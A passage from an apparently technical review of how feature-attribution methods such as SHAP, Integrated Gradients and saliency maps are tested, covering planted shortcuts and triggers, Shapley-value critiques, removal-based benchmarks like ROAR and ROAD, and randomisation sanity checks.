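Zhou and colleagues applied this to photographs of easily confused bird species. They used five artifacts (a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, a change in brightness and a shift in hue) and trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of species and a random artifact. About 70 of the networks reached a test accuracy above 95%. For these, they measured the share of the total absolute score that fell inside the affected area $A$:

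$$\text{share}(A) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

The share of the attribution scores that falls inside the affected area should be close to 100%, because the rest of the image contains nothing that predicts the label. None of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the affected area covered an average of 40% of the image. Scores spread evenly over the whole image would have averaged 40%.

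The results also depended on the artifact. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent, so they could mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is partly because methods like LIME work by hiding parts of the image, which can remove a watermark but can't add a missing one. Making an artifact more visible raised its share consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. No method was reliable on the faint artifacts, which people are least likely to notice without help.

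In another experiment, the labels kept some of their connection with the birds. Suppose $r = 0.8$ and a network is right every time. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, the birds alone give at most 80%, and the artifact alone gives 100%. The artifact therefore adds 50 points if it is added before the birds and at least 20 if it is added after them. The Shapley formula averages the two, so the artifact should get at least 35 of the 50 points gained over guessing, or 70% of the credit. In general, its share should be at least $1.5 - r$. Zhou and colleagues trained 120 networks with values of $r$ from 0.5 to 1. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, but its scores followed the expected pattern only for watermarks and not for the other artifacts.

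They ran a similar test on text, using 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The networks they trained were right more than 97% of the time, which was possible only by using the articles. These networks used attention, which gives each word a weight when combining the words into a summary of the text. Many people interpret these weights as importance scores. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention in the first network. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3%.

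A harder version of the test changed the articles in both halves of each review but linked them to the label in only one half. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, about the same as the uninformative ones, so a reader could not have told from the weights which articles the network was using.

Rationale models, which first select some of the words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better. On the easier version of the test, nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. On the harder version, some of them, especially those trained by reinforcement learning, missed informative articles and selected uninformative ones. The design guarantees that the prediction depends only on the selected words, but some of those words may not affect it.

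These results are from 2021, and the image networks were small by current standards. Even a carefully planted feature also leaves some doubt about what a trained network has learned. *AttributionLab* (2023) addresses this by specifying the network as well as the data, so the right answer doesn't depend on training. This makes the test less realistic. *AttributionLab* acknowledges that its setting may look primitive next to real images and trained networks, and proposes it as a laboratory check before a method goes into use. Failing in such a simple setting is a good reason to distrust a method, but passing is weaker evidence of how it will do on a large network.

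### Planted triggers

A trojan is a weakness that a developer deliberately trains into a network. An image network with a trojan chooses a particular class whenever the image contains a small patch, called the trigger. Because the trigger causes the wrong answer, a good attribution method should highlight it.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods from Captum, a widely used software library, on images with such triggers. They measured the average absolute difference between each map of scores and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. Most methods usually beat a simple edge detector, which finds outlines without using the network. But all except occlusion almost always did worse than a blank map of zeros. Occlusion, a method from 2013, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

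A map can show the trigger clearly and still have a higher average error than a blank map. Suppose the trigger covers 1% of the image. A blank map is wrong by 1 on that 1% and right elsewhere, so its average error is 0.01. A map that scores the whole trigger at 1 and the rest of the image at 0.02 has an average error of about 0.02, even though anyone looking at it would see the trigger at once. Faint scores spread over thousands of pixels also lower the share that Zhou and colleagues measured. But the blank map is not hard to beat for a method that keeps background scores close to zero, since highlighting a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else is enough.

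Occlusion's success makes sense because a trigger is a compact patch that loses its effect when covered, so covering patches tests for it almost directly. Occlusion would probably do less well on an artifact such as a change in hue, which has no patch to cover.

### Confirming a suspected shortcut and discovering an unsuspected one

Everyone who ran these tests knew which feature to look for. A developer checking a new model usually doesn't, which makes the task much harder. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the two situations separately in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

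They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In some of the training sets, one class carried a shortcut: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a network used the shortcut, they added it to images the network had placed in other classes. If the network then moved more than 85% of these images to the shortcut's class, they called the network a shortcut model. They called it a normal model if the figure stayed below 10% for every class and every shortcut.

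The table gives their results for images with the hospital tag. Each number is the similarity between a method's map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Values of 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity, and values above 0.75 indicate high similarity. A good method would have a high value for the shortcut model and a low value for the normal model, which ignores the tag.

| Images | Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
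|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Shortcut | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Shortcut | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The methods seem to find the tag in the shortcut models, but they also tend to highlight it in the normal models, which don't use it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's map was closer to the ideal for the normal model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71). Guided backpropagation had the highest values throughout, including the highest false-alarm values. This fits the earlier finding that its maps barely change when researchers randomise the network's weights, since a method that mostly traces visible outlines will trace a tag whether or not the network uses it.

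Some of the similarity may come from the measure. An ideal map is blank outside the tag, so a mostly dark map matches it over most of the image. This would inflate both rows of each pair but wouldn't explain why they are so close. The methods did worse on the blurred background, where they gave little indication that the network relied on the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the shortcut model's maps with a normal model's maps for ordinary images without the tag, to imitate a developer who doesn't suspect it. If the maps look alike, the developer won't see anything wrong in them. The similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation, so its maps changed little. It was only 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods, so their maps did differ. But a developer can't tell from that difference which model has the problem or what the problem is, and a developer with only one model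 can't make the comparison.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some methods may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. It too compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, using a score that can be compared directly across types of explanation. Such a score can show that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but not whether a person could use that information without a clean model for comparison.

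Adebayo and colleagues showed 200 participants the predictions of dog-breed classifiers and asked how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and some were warned about possible shortcuts. For models that relied on shortcuts, the median rating was 4 among participants who saw no explanation. It was 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned. The only median below 3 was a 2, from participants who had been warned and who used TCAV, which measures how strongly a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

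The SmoothGrad maps may have made people more cautious, since normal models shown with the same maps had a median rating of 4. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and a neutral reviewer might well approve a faulty medical system. The results also show some signs of noise, since among participants who were warned but saw no explanation, the normal models had a lower median than the shortcut models.

Attributions have sometimes revealed unsuspected problems, such as the design flaw that Integrated Gradients exposed in the molecule network. Isolated successes show that discovery is possible, but not how many problems the same methods miss, which planted tests can measure.

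Attribution methods work best on a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, such as a timestamp. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, a developer who knows about the timestamp can test for it more directly by running the model on the same images with and without it and comparing the predictions. That test isn't available for a shortcut nobody suspects, and the evidence that attributions find such shortcuts is weak. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before examining the real model, developers train one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. This check can reveal that a method misses blur or hue, for instance, but it can't cover artifacts that nobody thought to include.

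### Classifiers small enough to analyse exactly

Researchers who plant a feature in a model know the right answer for that one feature. For a very small classifier, they can work out the role of every feature by listing all the possible inputs. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who work on logical methods of explanation, have used such classifiers to argue that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining predictions.

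Their argument depends on a logical definition of relevance. Take a model $f$, an input $v$ and its prediction $f(v)$. A set of features $S$ guarantees the prediction if fixing those features at their present values forces the same prediction, whatever values the other features take:

$$\text{for every input } x, \text{ if } x_S = v_S \text{ then } f(x) = f(v).$$

A guaranteeing set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is logically relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise. The relevant features are also exactly those that appear in at least one minimal set of features that someone would have to change to get a different prediction.

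*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) includes a function of four features, each 0 or 1. The function outputs 1 when $x_4 = 1$ and exactly two of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0 because the first three features are all 1.

Fixing $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ at 1 guarantees this output, because three of them are then 1 rather than two. A set that leaves out any of the three does not guarantee it. If $x_1$ were free, for example, the input could be (0, 1, 1, 1), which has an output of 1. The only minimal set is therefore $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$, and $x_4$ is irrelevant.

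If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the average output used to compute the Shapley values depends only on how many of the first three features are known and whether $x_4$ is known.

| Known among $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Average output, $x_4$ unknown | Average output, $x_4$ known | Added by $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

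Over all the orders, $x_4$ is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its score is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about +0.17. The four scores must add up to the prediction minus the average output, 0 − 3/16. The other three features have identical roles, so they split the remainder equally and each scores −23/192, or about −0.12.

The irrelevant feature therefore has the largest absolute score of the four. Someone who examined the features in order of absolute score would start with the only one that plays no part in guaranteeing the prediction or in the smallest changes that would reverse it.

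### How often this happens

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* lists several mismatches of this kind. An irrelevant feature can have a non-zero score, a relevant feature can have a score of zero, and an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. *A Refutation* proves that functions with these mismatches exist for any number of features above two or three.

Huang and Marques-Silva also measured how common these problems are by checking every Boolean function of four features. For more than 99% of the functions, at least one input gives an irrelevant feature a non-zero score. For more than 55%, at least one input makes an irrelevant feature outrank a relevant one. An irrelevant feature outranks all the others, as in the example above, in only 1.9% of the functions. These percentages count a function if the problem arises for any of its 16 inputs, so the share of individual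 predictions affected may be much lower. Most of these functions are also very unlike the models people would train on real data.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to this last objection, that the critics should have used practical examples and complex classifiers, by arguing that the number of counterexamples already found is enough evidence that the scores mislead for arbitrarily many classifiers. This is true, but it only shows that the scores can mislead. Létoffé and colleagues extend the argument to models with continuous inputs and outputs, including some without sudden jumps. These models, which they also built for the purpose, show that the effect doesn't come from using only zeros and ones.

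Small classifiers also make it possible to check the SHAP software against exact Shapley values. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* did this for decision trees trained on six public datasets with between six and ten features. For a fair comparison, it gave the software data in which all inputs were equally likely, as the exact calculation assumes. It then counted the pairs of features that the software ranked in the wrong order. Only 113 of 3,200 predictions, or 3.5%, had no wrong pair, and 29% had four or fewer. The count includes reversed pairs whose exact scores are nearly equal, so it can exaggerate the practical harm. Still, there is little reason to use an approximate ranking with so few features, because an exact one is available.

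### Relevance and average contribution

The main reply to the critique is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. In the example, the positive score of $x_4$ correctly describes its effect on the expected output, although the prediction is 0. The output is never 1 when $x_4$ is 0, so learning that $x_4 = 1$ doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8 for a person who knows nothing else about the input. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* acknowledges a version of this objection, that some methods are meant to rank features by importance, not to select a set that guarantees the prediction.

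The lender's formula shows the same difference without any unusual logic. Late payments are logically relevant for the applicant with incomes of 40, because fixing the two incomes doesn't guarantee a prediction of 30%. The critics' standard would therefore make this applicant's score of zero for late payments a mistake, although the score correctly describes the comparison with the average applicant.

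Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading unless they are zero for all the irrelevant features and no others. SHAP scores are misleading by that definition, but they mislead only people who expect them to indicate relevance. The critics have good evidence that many people do. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* quotes an early paper on Shapley-based explanations as saying that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. In the formal axiom, no influence means adding nothing to any coalition, and $x_4$ doesn't meet that condition. A reader who takes the phrase in its everyday sense will expect a zero for $x_4$ and draw the wrong conclusion from +0.17. The critique therefore refutes a common interpretation of the scores but doesn't show an error in the calculation.

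Logical relevance has weaknesses as a measure of importance. A feature is either relevant or not, so one that changes the output by a thousandth counts as much as one that reverses a decision. Relevance also depends on every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur. If stated and verified income always agree, a set containing only one of them may fail to guarantee the prediction just because the model would predict differently for an applicant whose incomes disagree. Marginal removal has the same problem with impossible inputs.

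### Shapley values built on guarantees

The critics have since proposed keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that people should give up existing SHAP scores where rigour is essential, and offers the redefined scores as a solution to the earlier problems. The new value function is the one from the last section, which is 1 for a guarantee and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is then the share of orders in which revealing that feature completes a guarantee. Political scientists measure a voter's power in the same way, by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

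In the worked example, a guarantee is complete when the last of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ arrives, so each gets a score of ⅓ and $x_4$ gets zero. A second function from *A Refutation* gives less even scores. At the input (0, 0, 1, 1) its minimal sets are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_4\}$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant.

| Feature | Relevant? | Usual Shapley score | Score based on guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
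| $x_1$ | yes | −1/8 | 1/6 |
| $x_2$ | yes | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| $x_3$ | no | +1/12 | 0 |
| $x_4$ | yes | 0 | 1/6 |

Both sets of scores rank $x_2$ first, since every guarantee depends on it, but they differ on $x_3$ and $x_4$. The usual score for $x_4$ is zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. It raises the average output when $x_1$ is already known and lowers it by the same amount when $x_2$ is already known. The same cancellation occurs when $x_3$ is also known.

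Létoffé and colleagues list properties that their value function has and the usual one lacks. A feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores stay the same if someone relabels the classes, and they also work when the classes are names instead of numbers. But the scores can fail to distinguish between features when the output is a quantity. In the lender's formula, it takes all three features to guarantee a prediction of exactly 30%, so each feature scores ⅓. The same would be true for every applicant and for any other non-zero weights. Létoffé and colleagues allow a set of features to count as guaranteeing the prediction if the output can't move by more than a chosen tolerance. The scores then depend on that tolerance, which the analyst has to choose, much like a baseline.

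The new scores are also difficult to compute, because for complex models there is no practical way to check whether a set of features guarantees the prediction over all possible inputs. The critics' software, nuSHAP, instead checks a sample and accepts a guarantee if no sampled input contradicts it. It then estimates the Shapley values by sampling orders of the features. The check can accept a false guarantee if the sample lacks the inputs that would contradict it. For example, in a training set of precise measurements, the explained input may be the only one with its exact value of some feature, and that feature will then seem to guarantee the prediction by itself.

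Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits, using the same samples for both programs. Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top few features. Average agreement was 0.84 on the iris dataset, which has only four features, about 0.7 on another small dataset, between 0.3 and 0.4 on census data about income, and 0.00 on the digits. They conclude that the two programs' results are essentially uncorrelated, which is fair for the digits but too strong for the smallest datasets.

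They present the comparison as a test of how well SHAP ranks features, with nuSHAP's ranking as the standard. That standard suits someone who wants to know which features keep a prediction from changing. But SHAP and nuSHAP compute different things, so low agreement between them is not evidence of error for someone who wants to know why a prediction differs from the average.

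## Can scores be checked when the right answer is unknown?

A developer checking the scores for an ordinary trained network has no planted feature to look for and can't list every possible input. Deng and colleagues call this lack of a known right answer one of the main obstacles to testing faithfulness. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. They alter the input and check whether the output changes as expected from the scores, or they alter the network and check whether the scores change too.

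### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test ranks the features by score, removes them in that order and records the output after each removal. If the scores are right about which features raise the output, the output should fall quickly. The usual summary is the area under the curve of outputs. With $d$ features, and $o_k$ for the output after $k$ removals, it is

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{o_{k-1}+o_k}{2}.$$

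The applicant with two incomes of 20 and no late payments has scores of +10, +10 and −5. Removing a feature means replacing its value with the average applicant's.

| | Highest score first | Lowest score first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 35% | 35% |
| One feature removed | 25% | 40% |
| Two features removed | 15% | 30% |
| All three removed | 20% | 20% |
| Area | 22.5 | 32.5 |

The correct order gives the smaller area, which is better. An insertion test instead starts from the average applicant and restores the features one at a time, so a larger area is better. Here, restoring them in the correct order takes the risk from 20% to 30%, 40% and then 35%, for an area of 32.5, while the reverse order gives 22.5. Sarpong and Commey credit Petsiuk and colleagues with introducing both curves for images, where insertion can start from a blurred copy.

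The example isn't an independent check of the scores, because the test uses the same baseline that produced them.

### When the damage itself changes the output

Removing features one at a time creates inputs unlike any in the training data. Suppose the lender's model has an extra term, −0.5 × |stated income − verified income|, which is zero for every real applicant because the two incomes always agree. When the deletion test changes stated income to 60 but leaves verified income at 20, the risk falls from 35% to 5% instead of to 25%. The mismatch accounts for 20 points of that 30-point fall. The area shrinks from 22.5 to 15.8, so the scores seem better, although no real prediction has changed. Computing scores by marginal removal creates the same kind of impossible input.

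This effect can be very large in image networks. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

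### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues built their test, ROAR (Remove And Retrain), on this comparison. They score every pixel in the training and test images, replace a share of the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring, with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. Lower accuracy on the altered test images indicates better scores. They used three collections of photographs, replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and repeated the training five times for each setting.

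The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking of the pixels at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did no better than random, although it averages the gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

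### Retraining tests the data as much as the model

ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one that produced the scores. The lender can drop stated income and refit without losing accuracy, so ROAR would rate stated income as unimportant, even though the original formula uses it and its score of +10 is correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes and that redundant features are a problem. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were still very likely informative to the original model, and that redundancy should show up as a sudden fall in accuracy once the last copy of the information is removed.

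To defend retraining, they used artificial data in which only four of 16 features carried information about the label. They removed the other 12 first, which they regarded as the worst possible order. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell early, which made the order look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the informative features.

Part of the early fall, however, reflected what the original model used. All 16 features contained a shared source of noise, and a linear model can use an uninformative feature to cancel it. If one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. The model then depends on both features, although the second is unrelated to the label. Retraining hid this dependence because the four informative features were enough for a new model. *GANMEX* (2020)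 accordingly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

### ROAD and the shape of the hole

Retraining also lets a network learn from where features were removed. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image, and the test blanks out the object because a good method scored it as important. A new network can learn the answer from the position of the blank area. Its accuracy stays high, so the good method gets a bad result.

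Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network only on black-and-white masks showing which pixels had a high score. With masks from one attribution method, the network's accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

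Their remedy, ROAD (Remove And Debias), fills the holes so that they are hard to recognise. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it each have a weight of 1/6, and the four at its corners each have a weight of 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all of them together. ROAD then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn the averaging rule.

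Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the highest-scoring pixels first, then again by removing the lowest-scoring pixels first. The two rankings should be similar. The table gives the rank correlation between pairs of rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Holes filled with one fixed colour | Holes filled from neighbours |
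|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients ranked worst of four related methods in one removal order and best in the other. Filling them from neighbouring pixels removed this contradiction. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, so ROAD skips retraining and tests the original network. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

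### Blurred maps get better results

Agreement between two versions of a test doesn't show that either is right, because both may have the same bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a workshop in 2026) identifies such a bias in ROAR and ROAD. It first compares two ways of removing pixels, neither of which uses information about the network. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. This is because scattered missing pixels can be guessed from the pixels around them, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

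A method can therefore do well in ROAR just because its maps are smooth, with high scores grouped in large patches. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several methods. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. The size of the benefit varied, and results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive. Even without added blur, the smoothness of a method's maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

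They also give a small example of how scores can do better in ROAR while losing all information about the model. Suppose the label equals the first of two independent coin flips. Half of the models rely on the first flip, and the other half, which are bad models, rely on the second. Scores that correctly identify the flip each model uses lead ROAR to remove the first flip only half the time. A rule that always picks the first flip, whatever the model, removes all information about the label every time, so it gets the better result.

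This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in 2018. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Some of the two methods' advantage may come from the shape of what they remove.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing heat maps by altering the network instead of the input. In the weight test, they replace the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compare the new maps with the originals. In the label test, they shuffle the training labels, train a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map barely changes in either test, it can't explain what the network learned.

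The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM.

The maps that failed resemble the output of an edge detector, and even a very simple network can produce such edges without any training. Suppose the network passes a single 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby filter results are positive. Within a uniform area, the same ones are positive around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same gradient. This changes at an edge, so the edge stands out even if the filter's weights are random.

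Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. After several layers were randomized, their maps still looked like the original image, and their absolute scores ranked the pixels in much the same order as before. But the rank correlation of the signed scores with the original ones fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

### Signs, zeros and noise

The contrast between absolute and signed scores was already in dispute. Adebayo and colleagues had published early results in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) argued that two choices in the analysis caused the apparent failure of Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits.

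Dropping the signs made different sets of scores look more alike. For example, (+3, −2, +1) and (−3, +2, −1) are opposites, but they become identical without their signs. Counting pixels that must have a score of zero also inflated the similarity. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and those pixels must score zero because they match the black baseline. Even if the remaining pixels had random positive scores, these shared zeros would give two sets of scores a rank correlation of about 0.98.

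When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the trained and random networks' scores fell to 0. When they dropped the signs but left out the black pixels, it levelled off at around 0.4. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives 0.42, so the remaining similarity comes from the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula. This answers the objection that signed scores don't depend on the network, but it doesn't settle the question for the heat maps people usually look at, which often omit the signs. Sundararajan and Taly agree that the way scores are displayed needs more work.

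Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with another common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares two maps patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If a method produces pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A map of random numbers would therefore pass the test with an excellent result. The plain gradient is noisy in deep networks, which may explain part of its success.

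### What a partly random network keeps

Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. When the test randomises only the upper layers, the lower layers still work as before. If they don't respond to a patch of plain grass, the layers above them can't either, so the grass should have a low score both before and after. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original outputs, so a faithful explanation should also change very little.

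Strong signals also tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the more active group a positive total. By their theorem, the less active group's total will be larger only about 3% of the time.

Whether a method passes also depends on the task. When an image shows a single object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from the random network's maps. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods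 that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights, but that results depended on how the researchers drew those weights.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be pass or fail. A method passes if randomising the network changes its explanation, but a larger change is not evidence of a better explanation. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat passing as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that reversed the sign of every correct score would pass whenever the correct method did.

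### Recent tests against random networks

Researchers have taken up only some of these criticisms. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings, but it still ranks pixels by their absolute scores. Even its most complete randomisation keeps some trained parts, which in one network include the weights that determine how parts of the image attend to one another. Some similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation could therefore be legitimate.

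*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) shows that whether a method passes a randomisation test can depend on how the maps are compared. It randomised the last three layers of an image network and compared the maps that a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation produced before and after. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and a comparison of edge directions gave 0.99, so the maps seemed not to have changed and the method fails by both measures. It arguably passes by structural similarity (SSIM), which was only 0.45 to 0.56.

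A better baseline is the similarity between the explanations of two random networks. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to a trained weather-forecasting network and to copies with five different sets of random weights. The random copies' scores always resembled one another more than they resembled the trained network's scores. The spatial patterns in the scores also had almost no correlation with the input, so the scores were not simply reproducing the weather map. This is good evidence that the scores depend on what the network learned, though they could still misrepresent it.

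Random networks can expose weak evaluation methods as well as weak explanations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which separate a language model's internal activity into many patterns. A second language model describes each pattern, and the description is marked on how well it predicts which texts will activate the pattern. Marks for models with random weights were generally closer to the trained model's marks than to a control's. An explanation can therefore do well on an automatic test even when the network has learned nothing, although the study didn't examine attribution scores.

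### When the tests disagree

The two families of tests can rank the same methods in opposite ways. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the output fell. On this test, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the randomisation test, guided backpropagation did much worse than those three.

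Neither result settles which method is more faithful. The randomisation test favours noisy maps. Blurring a patch mainly removes its edges, so it may favour guided backpropagation, which tends to trace edges. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their occlusion test uses partly implausible images and that altering the images another way would give different measurements.

Some disagreement between the tests is reasonable because they check for different things. Rong and colleagues note that one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding relevant ones, so even the two removal orders needn't agree perfectly. A correlation near zero is harder to justify, since both orders are supposed to measure faithfulness to the same network. Deng and colleagues' 2025 survey reports that evaluation strategies often reach very different conclusions and that none is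 widely accepted as objective. Song and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bora and colleagues that tries to estimate how inconsistent the measures themselves are.

One response is to compare methods across many settings and combine the results, as *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes with its Meta-Rank benchmark. A method that ranks highly throughout is less likely to do so because of one arbitrary choice of dataset, network or replacement colour. But if smooth maps score better in every setting, they will also score better in the combined results.

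## Do the scores survive retraining, small changes and a change of method?

Developers can also check scores by recomputing them after a change that seems irrelevant, such as retraining the model on the same data, altering the input slightly or switching to another attribution method. Scores often change after all three, but for different reasons, and in some cases the scores should change.

### Equally accurate models can rank features in opposite orders

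When the lender refitted its formula, no prediction changed, but the entire attribution score for income moved to stated income. A formula that used only verified income would fit the data equally well and move the score to verified income instead. Which formula the lender gets therefore depends on incidental details of training, such as the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices.

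Real features are rarely exact copies, but the same problem arises whenever two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns wouldn't change the statistical pattern of the data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that for any model that relies more on the first feature, exchanging the two features' roles gives a new model with the same average error and the two scores reversed.

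Some training procedures widen the gap between the scores of correlated features. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated features, it uses up much of the information they share, so later trees gain less from splitting on the other. Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the two features' scores, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. The ratio is 5.3 when the correlation is 0.9. They assume that scores are proportional to the number of splits on each feature, but in their own simulations the ratio of splits was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. Random forests train their trees independently, so the scores of interchangeable features even out as the number of trees grows.

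### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

The main theorem in the paper concerns rankings of features by a global score, such as the mean absolute SHAP score. It defines three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher score in that model.
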